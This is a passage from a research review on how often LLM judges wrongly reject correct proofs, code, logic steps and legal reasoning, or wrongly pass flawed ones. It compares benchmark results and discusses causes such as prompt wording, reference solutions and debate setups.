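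In one case in the paper that at first looks like a particularly bad false alarm, the problem asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum-weight set of connections exactly when two properties hold. One direction of that statement is false, and a solver gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample valid but scored the solution 0.75 because the task had been to prove the statement.

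According to DeepSeek-V3's grading, however, the solution also claimed that one of the two properties alone settled the question. The human expert marked that claim as false in GPT-5 Pro's solution and gave the solution 0.25. If DeepSeek-V3 was grading the same solution, or one with the same flaw, it correctly failed the solution but for the wrong reason.

### Newer judges on proofs that are hard to judge

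*AdvancedMathBench* includes newer judges than QEDBench. In its VerifierBench test, eleven models, most of them from 2026, judged 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Its developers selected difficult cases by having a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times and keeping plausible proofs on which the model's verdicts varied.

Experts with doctoral-level training then read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. A judge that rejects a whole proof because of a recoverable error therefore raises a false alarm, even though the error is real.

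| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2% | 36.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

All eleven judges passed invalid proofs at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones, and *AdvancedMathBench* identifies missed errors as the main weakness. That describes Claude Opus 4.8 well but the GPT models less well, since GPT-5.2's two rates are almost equal. A breakdown of GPT-5.5's mistakes shows 95 valid proofs rejected and 112 invalid ones passed.

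In the breakdown, 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms came from excessive strictness. The model often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B made only 17 false alarms, 12 from strictness and 5 from reading the problem or proof differently, but it passed 251 invalid proofs.

Models that write better proofs may also be harsher judges. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the eleven models both wrote proofs and judged proofs by others. The better proof writers tended to catch more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, but that correlation was weaker (−0.49) and, with only eleven models, could easily be due to chance.

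GPT-5.5 was the best writer, and it rejected about 47% of the valid proofs in this group. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected less than 1%. The scoring behind these figures also requires the judge's explanation to be sound, but that requirement makes almost no difference to either model's results on valid proofs across the full benchmark.

Lu and colleagues found roughly the opposite for whole answers, where larger judges rejected fewer correct ones. Most of the problems they used had a definite answer that a capable judge could confirm. In a proof, a capable judge can also find more gaps to object to.

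Within this benchmark, GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate is 21% on the full set, 37% on a sample of 94 proofs that the developers held back to test their own verifier, and 47% on the doctoral-level problems. All three rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the developers selected proofs on which verdicts tend to vary.

### Judges that award points

Mathematics competitions usually score proofs from 0 to 7, so a judge can be too harsh without rejecting a proof outright. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. They compared many ways of building an automatic grader. The best, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median score.

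ProofGrader scored 12.2% of the proofs more than one point too low and 10.8% more than one point too high. When two experts graded the same proof, they differed by more than a point in 12.5% of cases, so ProofGrader disagreed with the experts by that much almost twice as often as they did with each other. The experts could see an AI-generated judgement before settling on a score, which may have brought their scores closer to the grader's.

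The 12.2% includes proofs that were only partly correct, so it is not a false-alarm rate. To find out what went wrong, Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions for which at least two of the five runs gave a score two or more points away from the expert score.

The clearest false alarms involved abandoned attempts. On a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and reached a valid proof. People grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the discarded work and in such cases gave correct proofs scores close to zero.

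ProofGrader also penalised some mistakes twice. A marking scheme awards points for reaching certain checkpoints and deducts points for errors. One mistake can keep a proof from reaching several checkpoints and also trigger a deduction for a major error, so a solution with real progress ends up with 0. In an example from Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 worked through several cases of a Putnam problem correctly but gave a wrong final expression. The penalty was excessive, but it wasn't strictly a false alarm because the solution did contain an error.

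A small slip could also lead a judge to reject everything after it. In a geometry problem from the 2023 USA olympiad, o3 used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point. ProofGrader then treated all the later claims about angles and collinear points as unproven. If a judge did this while labelling each step, one mislabelled point would produce a series of false alarms.

The marking scheme makes a large difference. Without it or the reference solution, o3 scored weak proofs (those the experts gave 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average. It scored strong proofs (those the experts gave 5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower without this material than with it. A judge without a reference can apparently be both too generous to bad proofs and too harsh on good ones.

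Telling o3 to follow the scheme strictly made it grade more harshly. The average score it gave fell from almost exactly the experts' level to 0.3 points below it, and its typical error grew. The looser instructions had let it give credit for valid alternative methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to score too high, became more accurate under the strict instructions.

Results are mixed on whether LLM judges favor their own proofs. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, while o3 scored its own about 0.4 points too low. QEDBench, by Gonzalez and colleagues, found almost no difference after controlling for proof quality.

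### Good agreement on average, with unfair individual scores

Luong and colleagues built a similar grader, ProofAutoGrader, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also receives a reference solution and marking guidelines, but it can award only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. They tested it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fourteen models each attempted all 60 problems, giving 840 solutions that both humans and ProofAutoGrader scored.

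The models' average scores from ProofAutoGrader correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Each average covers 30 problems, so a correct proof with a score of 0 and a wrong one with a score of 7 can cancel out. Luong and colleagues also note that individual scores are noisy, and recommend that a person check any individual result that matters.

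They also published a confusion matrix, a table that compares the human and automatic grades for each solution. The grades differed most often over whether a solution was "incorrect" or "partial". Both categories describe failed proofs, so these disagreements did not involve rejecting correct work.

Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader generally scores too high but is sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions". Their example is a geometry proof that took a completely different route from the reference solution. Its central lemma was false as written, but easy to prove once the missing condition was added, that a certain segment must keep a fixed slope. The human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0.

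The example is less clear-cut than the description suggests because the proof was not fully correct. ProofAutoGrader was right that the lemma was false as written, but it mistakenly treated a repairable omission as fatal, much as GPT-5.5 did with minor notation errors.

ProofAutoGrader also missed a fatal error in another solution. The solution started from two true statements, A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and in effect concluded that B ≥ C, which does not follow. The human grader gave it 0, but ProofAutoGrader described the step as a valid substitution.

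The instructions for ProofAutoGrader deal with one of ProofGrader's problems by requiring full points for a complete and correct final proof, even if the solution also contains discarded attempts.

### Translating proofs for a formal checker

A formal proof checker such as Lean may avoid these disagreements, but a correct proof can still fail if it is badly translated into Lean's language. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from explicit rules, so the translation must also spell out steps that a human reader would fill in without noticing.

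LeanSide, a system that translates student proofs for Lean, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs (20%) as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. False alarms can therefore occur even when a system ends with a formal check.

Translation can also hide errors. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using Lean for QEDBench, partly because a model may formally prove a statement that is weaker than, or different from, the one in the problem. An expert would then have to compare the two statements, so checking would still require the human judgement that Lean was supposed to replace.

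### Why do the rates differ so much?

The table compares the studies that measured both kinds of mistake. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest judge.

| Study | Unit judged | Grading standard | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Whole university-level proof | Experts pass minor oversights; judges apply stricter course rules | 3.4–16.1% | 34.4–72.1% |
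| *AdvancedMathBench* | Whole university-level proof, chosen as hard to judge | Only a fatal error makes a proof invalid | 3.6–33.1% | 26.2–62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Competition proof, scored 0 to 7 | Marking scheme for each problem | 12.2% of all proofs scored more than a point too low | 10.8% of all proofs scored more than a point too high |

The choice of judge accounts for much of the variation, as the ranges within each study show, and the choice of proofs matters too. Two closely related models, GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench and GPT-5.2 in VerifierBench, passed almost the same share of flawed proofs (34% and 35%), but their false-alarm rates were 11% and 33%. The selection of proofs in VerifierBench was weighted toward contentious ones, which probably explains part of the gap, though the models also differ.

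Another likely cause is the information a judge receives. QEDBench gave its judges a guide for each problem that listed which oversights still deserved a pass, while VerifierBench gave them only the problem and the proof, so they had to set their own standard. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of a shared standard by replacing the marking scheme their experts had used with newly generated ones. The average error of o3's scores rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20, although the model, the proofs and the reference solutions stayed the same.

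The experts' strictness affects both rates. The Hard2Verify annotators passed only about a fifth of the solutions. When experts accept fewer proofs, a judge has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and more of the proofs it accepts count as missed errors. The same verdicts could therefore look too harsh compared with one group of experts and too generous compared with another.

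## Do judges also reject correct work in code, logic and law?

Judges that only read a program reject a lot of correct code. There is less room for argument about whether a short program is correct than about whether a proof is complete, which experts can dispute, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the expected one.

### Correct programs in code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a Python function should do and asked whether a program met it. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and a closely matched buggy one, so the study could count both how often models rejected correct code and how often they accepted buggy code.

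These judges evaluated whole programs, not individual reasoning steps, so their false-alarm rates are more comparable to per-solution rates than to per-step rates.

Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third told the model to explain the problem and fix the code if its answer was no. The table covers the 164 HumanEval tasks. Each cell gives the share of correct programs rejected, followed by the share of buggy programs passed.

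| Judge | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

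With the simplest prompt, every judge rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. When asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o caught the last 4 buggy programs it had missed but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it passed fell from 19 to almost none.

Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. If GPT-4o kept to that order, errors in its explanations can't have caused the extra false alarms, so the request itself must have made a "no" more likely. The third prompt asks for further work only after a "no", which may suggest to the model that there is something to fix.

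The effect on some of the other judges is less certain. When Jin and Chen reran the third prompt while testing a remedy, Gemini's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, about the same as with the simplest prompt, and Claude's rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. Because the same prompt gave rates about ten points apart, a difference of that size between two prompts is weak evidence that the prompt caused it. GPT-4o's increase was much larger, and its rate was still 70.7% in the second run.

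With every prompt, all five judges rejected correct programs more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. Some of these rejections may be reasonable because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a description can allow several behaviours while the reference program implements only one. But nearly half of the judges' written objections were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would make it fail.

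### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the judge's own fix to test its objection. When a judge rejects a program and offers a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the verdict changes to "yes".
- If only the original passes, the fix broke a working program, and the verdict also changes to "yes".
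- If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

The filter cut the five judges' average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. No judge's rate of missed errors rose by more than 2.5 percentage points on any of the three collections.

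These results are less impressive than they look, because the filter uses the same tests that define a correct program in these benchmarks. A reviewer with those tests could run them and skip the judge. The experiment is good evidence that many of the objections were groundless, but we can learn little from it about how well the filter would work where tests are poor or missing.

The finding about prompts could well apply to reasoning steps, since any check can include a request for explanations or corrections. The filter is harder to transfer, because software can redo a calculation but most steps in a proof or a legal argument have no output to test.

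### Missing premises in logic puzzles

Hong, Zhang and colleagues tested 19 models on 4,640 short inferences, half of them fallacious, in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 classified 87.7% correctly, and most of the other models classified between 60% and 80% correctly. Telling the models which fallacy to look for made 14 of them less accurate. The published figures do not separate false alarms from missed errors.

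In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a step as valid only if its conclusion followed from the statements it cited. They built 900 puzzles, each with a list of rules and facts and a statement to prove. To check a model's proof, they had a language model translate each step into formal notation, then ran Prover9, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

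Under Rule 5 of one puzzle, "Operational" and "Dispensers" together imply "Controlled". QwQ-32B concluded "Controlled" from the first two conditions but left out Rule 5. Prover9 rejected the step because the two conditions alone do not imply "Controlled". All the language models that judged the step directly passed it. Wu and colleagues see this as a bias towards filling gaps, in which a judge supplies the missing premise itself.

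However, Rule 5 was part of the puzzle, so the conclusion was true and the gap was easy to repair. Many readers would excuse the omission, as *AdvancedMathBench*'s experts excused recoverable errors. It counts as a missed error here only because each step had to cite everything it used.

The same puzzle also produced a false alarm. A solution argued that one of two statements had to be true and that each ruled out infection, so there was no infection. The argument is valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp marked it as wrong. When the same model only translated the step and left the checking to Prover9, Prover9 accepted it.

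These two cases don't show which kind of mistake is more common. In a larger sample, three judges with access to reference solutions agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps. The best version of the Prover9 method agreed with the annotators on 98.8% without them. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the judges' disagreements were false alarms.

### Plausible changes to correct solutions

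*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake, although on mathematics rather than formal logic. The study used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

Three judges then assessed the altered step and the original step in separate runs, with only the preceding steps as context. In a second test, they read the whole solution and named the first step that did not follow, if any.

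| Judge | Correct steps flagged | Altered steps passed | Unaltered solutions rejected | Altered solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 5.3% | 49.3% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.4% | 8.0% | 40.4% | 5.8% |

The judges accepted some plausible-sounding errors. The altered steps that o4-mini missed tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. But false alarms were the bigger problem on whole solutions, where every judge rejected at least 40% of the unaltered ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also flagged almost 30% of the correct ones.

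The set-up may have caused some of these false alarms. The published prompts include the solution's steps but have no place for the problem itself. The single-step prompt also requires the earlier steps to contain all the information a step needs. If the judges were not given the problem, flagging a correct step that used a number from it would have been reasonable, and even the first step of a solution could look unsupported.

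Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the solutions and asked the same judges to rate, from 0 to 4, how much of the necessary reasoning was present. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave average ratings between 2.9 and 3.3. When GPT-4.1 could see the original solution and the deleted steps, it gave an average rating of only 2.2.

GPT-4.1 claimed to find a step that didn't follow in 55% of the intact solutions. Yet when about a tenth of the middle steps were missing, it still gave 93% of the solutions a 3 or 4 for completeness. These results suggest that a judge can be too strict or too generous depending on the question. They are compatible, since a complete solution can contain a wrong step. Only the completeness prompt included the problem, which may explain part of the difference.

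### Step-by-step legal reasoning

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure, the rules for how civil lawsuits proceed. Each question came with the relevant legal rules. The models produced 875 chains of thought with 4,844 steps, counting the conclusions, and an automatic evaluator built on GPT-4o checked them all.

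The evaluator checks each chain with separate prompts for errors in general, misinterpretations, irrelevant steps and invented facts, then combines the results with a final prompt. The prompts define the error types and include an example annotated by a person.

Human annotators checked 120 of the chains, which contained 537 steps before the conclusions. The evaluator flagged 44 of the 405 steps in which the annotators found no error, a false-alarm rate of 10.9%. It missed 17 of the 132 faulty steps, or 12.9%. The annotators were students who had the experts' answers to the questions. Three of them independently marked the same ten chains, and their agreement was high.

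These rates may not hold for the rest of the chains. The evaluator flagged about 23% of the steps in the 30 checked chains by Llama-3-8B, but across all 175 of that model's chains, it flagged about half of the steps in an average chain. The unchecked questions may have been harder for Llama, or the evaluator may have raised more false alarms on them.

One published example shows how hard it can be to classify a legal objection. Marla is attending a two-year course in Denver and has no definite plans to leave. Whether she is legally domiciled there depends on whether she intends to stay indefinitely. The evaluator flagged a step that called her intent "somewhat ambiguous", on the grounds that her plans were open-ended. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they explain the correct answer, so the flag looks like a false alarm.

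When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept the same prompts, the evaluator could barely tell correct steps from faulty ones. On chains written by Mistral-7B, Gemini flagged about 79% of the correct steps and 78% of the faulty ones, compared with 14% and 85% for GPT-4o.

### How much does the subject matter?

GPT-4o judged both programs and legal steps, but its false alarm rates can't be compared directly because one is per program and the other is per step. The checked legal chains averaged about 4.5 steps before the conclusion. If each correct step independently had a 10.9% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of chains with only correct steps would receive at least one. GPT-4o rejected between 26% and 88% of correct programs, depending on the prompt and the collection. The legal estimate falls within that range, so GPT-4o does not look clearly more or less likely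 to reject correct work in law than in code.

The wording of the prompt made a larger difference. On the same HumanEval programs, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised its false-alarm rate by 47 percentage points. Pandit and colleagues found a similar effect in competition mathematics, where many judges rejected more correct solutions when asked for the first error. But asking for errors does not always produce a high false-alarm rate, since GPT-4o flagged only about one correct step in nine when the legal prompts did so.

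One possible explanation is that the legal prompts defined what counted as an error, while the code prompts left the judge to decide what a short description required. None of these studies tested this by giving the same judge the same work with and without definitions. Definitions alone are not enough, because Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same ones as GPT-4o and still marked most of the correct steps as wrong.

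## Why does a judge reject a valid step for a reason that does not follow?

The rates so far count wrong verdicts, whatever reason the judge gave for them. The reason, or objection, needs a check of its own, with three questions:

- Is the objection true?
- Does it concern the step that the judge flagged?
- Does it show that this step is wrong?

A judge can make a true and relevant remark about a step without giving any ground for rejecting it.

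### Five bad objections to one valid step

Take this problem: *n* is a whole number. Show that *n*(*n* + 1) is even, and calculate it for *n* = 7. A model answers in four steps:

1. Every whole number is either even or odd.
2. If *n* is even, *n*(*n* + 1) is a multiple of an even number, so it is even.
3. If *n* is odd, *n* + 1 is even, so *n*(*n* + 1) is again a multiple of an even number and therefore even.
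4. For *n* = 7, the product is 7 × 8 = 54.

Steps 1 to 3 are a valid proof. Step 4 miscalculates 7 × 8, which is 56. Here are five objections a judge might raise against step 3.

| Objection to step 3 | Is it true? | Is it about step 3? | Does it show that step 3 is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For *n* = 5 the product is 35, which is odd." | No, 5 × 6 = 30 | Yes | No, though it would if it were true |
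| "The step assumes that *n* is a whole number without showing it." | Yes | Yes | No, the problem gives this |
| "The step does not explain why *n* + 1 is even." | Yes | Yes | No, the explanation takes one line |
| "7 × 8 is 56, not 54." | Yes | No, it is about step 4 | No |
| "The final answer is wrong, so the odd case must be wrong." | Only the first half | Yes | No, the slip is in step 4 |

A single multiplication shows that the counterexample is false. The other objections are harder to dismiss because each contains something true. The inference from the final answer is especially weak here, because 54 is even and so doesn't conflict with step 3.

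Few readers would ask a proof to explain why *n* + 1 is even when *n* is odd, which follows from writing *n* as 2*k* + 1, so that *n* + 1 = 2(*k* + 1). The human graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could pass a proof that skipped a step needing little reasoning, but they had to fail one that left out heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method.

Real errors can be harmless too, and a judge with no rule for discounting them may reject a sound argument. A prompt in *InT* (2026) includes such a rule, under which an error is critical only if it invalidates the current line of reasoning and the solution does not correct it later. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a test of an AI system on open mathematical problems, the system's critic rejected one solution at every stage, but human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

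### Badly supported is not the same as false

Suppose step 3 read: "*n*(*n* + 1) is even, because every product of two whole numbers is even." The reason is false, since 3 × 5 = 15, but the conclusion is true. Someone who concludes that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad commits what logicians call the argument from fallacy.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a real case in physics, reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Part of a question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because an amplitude falls, which was the wrong quantity. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

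A judge that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones should still reject that reasoning, but only because the conclusion doesn't follow. It has no basis for calling the conclusion false. The difference matters to whoever revises the solution, since a conclusion that doesn't follow calls for a better argument and a false one calls for a different answer.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for critics. A critic can claim that an answer contains a specific error, or that the answer can't be verified with reasonable effort because steps are missing. The critic must support either claim with evidence that a verifier can check, such as a counterexample.

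Someone defending a step can also commit the argument from fallacy, by concluding that the step is correct because an objection to it is wrong. Showing that 5 × 6 is 30 removes one objection to step 3, but it doesn't prove the step.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of AI oversight have mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. They have far less often examined whether a judge that rejects a flawed solution has found the real flaw.

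### What judges write when they are wrong

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did look at the reasoning behind verdicts. One model, the proposer, answers a problem. A critic then agrees or disagrees with the answer, and the two exchange arguments. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the judge also works without a critic, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with the proposer's defence of it.

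The tasks were 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Each verdict covers a whole answer, so the rates are per answer, not per step.

Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critics made mistakes of their own, however. Elasky and colleagues call every disagreement with a correct answer a fabricated objection, even if the critic made an honest mistake. Such objections made up 0.8% to 1.7% of all the critics' verdicts on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on the programs. Dividing by the number of correct answers gives these false-alarm rates:

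| Critic | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 16% | 37% |

Elasky and colleagues think that critics fabricate more on code because a wrong account of what a program does sounds plausible to anyone who isn't running it. On a puzzle, the example grids quickly expose a wrong rule. This explanation is reasonable, but no critic worked on both tasks, so the difference may come from the models instead. The puzzle rates are also based on only three false alarms.

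In the transcripts, one critic objected to a correct program after tracing it by hand without a line that reduces a counter after each round. Its trace ended in −1, while the correct output was 3. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Another critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle and predicted the same row as the proposer, but objected because it misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7.

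In a third case, the proposer and the critic agreed that a program was correct, and the judge overruled both. It objected that index −1 in Python refers to the last item of a list, so one line would overwrite that item. Python does treat index −1 this way, but the program never runs that line when the index is −1, because the line just above prevents it.

To look for patterns, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts with a fixed questionnaire. They sorted the reasoning into four modes:

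- **Verification:** the judge does its own work, for example by tracing the program or constructing a counterexample.
- **Shortcut:** the judge relies on what the others wrote without doing that work.
- **Frame inheritance:** the judge adopts the proposer's rule or way of dividing up the problem, and checks the answer only against that.
- **Rationalisation:** the judge constructs a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

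The reviewer found rationalisation in 67% to 100% of wrong rejections, depending on the models, the task and what the judge had read. When judges wrongly rejected puzzle answers, they had typically derived a slightly wrong rule. Wrong acceptances on the puzzles instead involved frame inheritance in 89% to 100% of cases. On the programs, 92% to 100% of wrong acceptances by gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B involved shortcuts. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges wrongly accept answers because they do too little work, and wrongly reject them by "doing the wrong work".

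The part about wrong acceptances fits what Mittal and Arike saw in o4-mini's reasoning about altered solution steps. The model tended to write phrases like "directly follows" when it wrongly accepted a step, whereas when it caught the alteration, it wrote that the step contradicted the context. But such phrases mostly restate the verdict, so they are weak evidence of how much the model checked first.

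The evidence on wrong rejections is weaker than the percentages suggest. Almost any wrong rejection that comes with an argument will count as rationalisation, because the category covers every plausible explanation for a wrong verdict. The reviewer was also given different prompts for right and wrong verdicts, and no person checked its labels. The result shows that judges usually argue for their wrong rejections, but not whether a bad argument led to the rejection or the judge found the argument afterwards.

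### Mistakes in redoing the work

A judge may redo a step, make a mistake, and mark the original step wrong because the results differ. The critic that skipped a line of the program did this. The evidence for this cause comes mostly from transcripts.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gives two examples from olympiad problems. In one, the reviewer stated, without justification, a formula for the largest number of bishops that fit on a chessboard under a certain restriction. The formula gives 42, but the correct answer is 38. In the other, the reviewer used a well-known theorem about triangles to argue that 17 circles could not all be distinct. In response, the model that had written the solution changed its correct answer, 17, to 7. Tanveer picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

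In both cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was checking its own answers. It rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers (35%) and caught 85% of its wrong ones. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected one of the same 52 and caught 56% of the wrong ones. Flash-Lite had just answered those 52 problems correctly, so an inability to solve them probably doesn't explain most of its false alarms.

Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison. Both models reviewed the same text, but it included only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have made some steps look unsupported. In addition, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off early and were counted as acceptances, so its true rejection rates could be higher.

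The debate study is closer to an experiment because it varied how much help Claude Opus 4.5 had when judging puzzle answers. The rates below are calculated from the published shares.

| What Opus 4.5 read | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 35% | 40% |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 4% | 70% |
| The answer and the critic's opening statement | 1% | 49% |

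A judge that saw only the answer had to work out the puzzle's rule itself. Elasky and colleagues report that such judges sometimes derived a wrong rule and rejected the right answer. Showing the judge the proposer's defence removed most of these false alarms, as we would expect if the judge's mistakes in deriving the rule had caused them.

But the judge also accepted far more wrong answers after reading the defence, and the Youden index stayed at about 0.25. The defence therefore made the judge more likely to accept answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The critic's statement did make it better at this, raising the index to about 0.50.

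### Missing conventions

A judge may also reject a step because it leaves out a premise that every specialist takes for granted, as in the matrix proof described earlier. No study covered here isolates this cause, but some developers have built safeguards against it.

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each with a stated justification. Judges check every change, using prompts that include a warning that language models fabricate things and an instruction to look for errors. Because such judges can be too strict, a "pedantry filter" re-examines each rejection and overrules it if every objection is trivial.

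If the rejection stands, the system can add a convention of the field as an explicit premise, but only if practitioners assume the convention by default, a published source supports it, and adding it fully resolves the objection.

Even with both safeguards, Theoria declined 58 of 155 correct answers (37%), while it certified 8 of 30 wrong ones (27%). The system also declines an answer when it can't rewrite the solution in the required form, so the 37% is not the judges' false-alarm rate. Saldivar and Slivinski took over-strict objections seriously, but their safeguards don't show how many false alarms come from a missing convention. To find out, someone would have to give the same judge the same steps with and without the convention written down.

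### Prompts that presuppose an error

An instruction to find the error suggests that there is one. Experiments have tested the prompt's effect more directly than most other causes. As described earlier, most judges on Hard2Verify raised more false alarms when they had to name the first error, and so did GPT-4o in code review when it had to supply a fix.

Elasky and colleagues tested their own prompt after noticing that a judge sometimes invented counterexamples to programs that both the proposer and the critic had accepted. The prompt contained four special instructions:

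- work through an example before deciding;
- treat the proposer's defence as biased;
- reject a program only with a concrete input that makes it fail;
- lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

They removed all four and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. When the judges saw only the answer, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The larger Qwen3.5-122B's score barely changed, and gpt-oss-20B's fell from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because that model produced more unreadable verdicts.

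Elasky and colleagues suggest that the sceptical instructions had pushed the smaller Qwen judge to overrule correct answers, but that can't fully explain why it scored higher with the shorter prompt. With the original prompt, false alarms made up only 4.7% of its verdicts, and missed errors 17.0%. Eliminating every false alarm would have raised its score to only about 0.71, so the shorter prompt must also have helped it catch more errors. The experiment is also a poor test of whether sceptical instructions cause false alarms, because it removed them together with two instructions that protect correct answers.

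*RefGrader* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It asked a model to find all the errors in a proof and then grade the proof from 0 to 7, and the model still gave weak proofs too many points.

The choice of judge can also matter far more than the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the same instructions for finding the first false step in 237 physics solutions. Claude Fable 5 rejected 4% of the error-free solutions and caught 73% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the faulty solutions but also rejected 92% of the error-free ones.

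### Distrust of another route

Many judges receive a reference solution, so a valid solution that takes a different route may look wrong to them. ProofAutoGrader may have given an unconventional geometry proof a zero for this reason.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to physics questions from schools and universities, sometimes with a deliberately false solution as the reference. The false solutions made the marks less accurate and led the models to mark correct work as wrong. This shows that judges defer to a reference that contradicts the answer, but not that they distrust a different route to the same answer.

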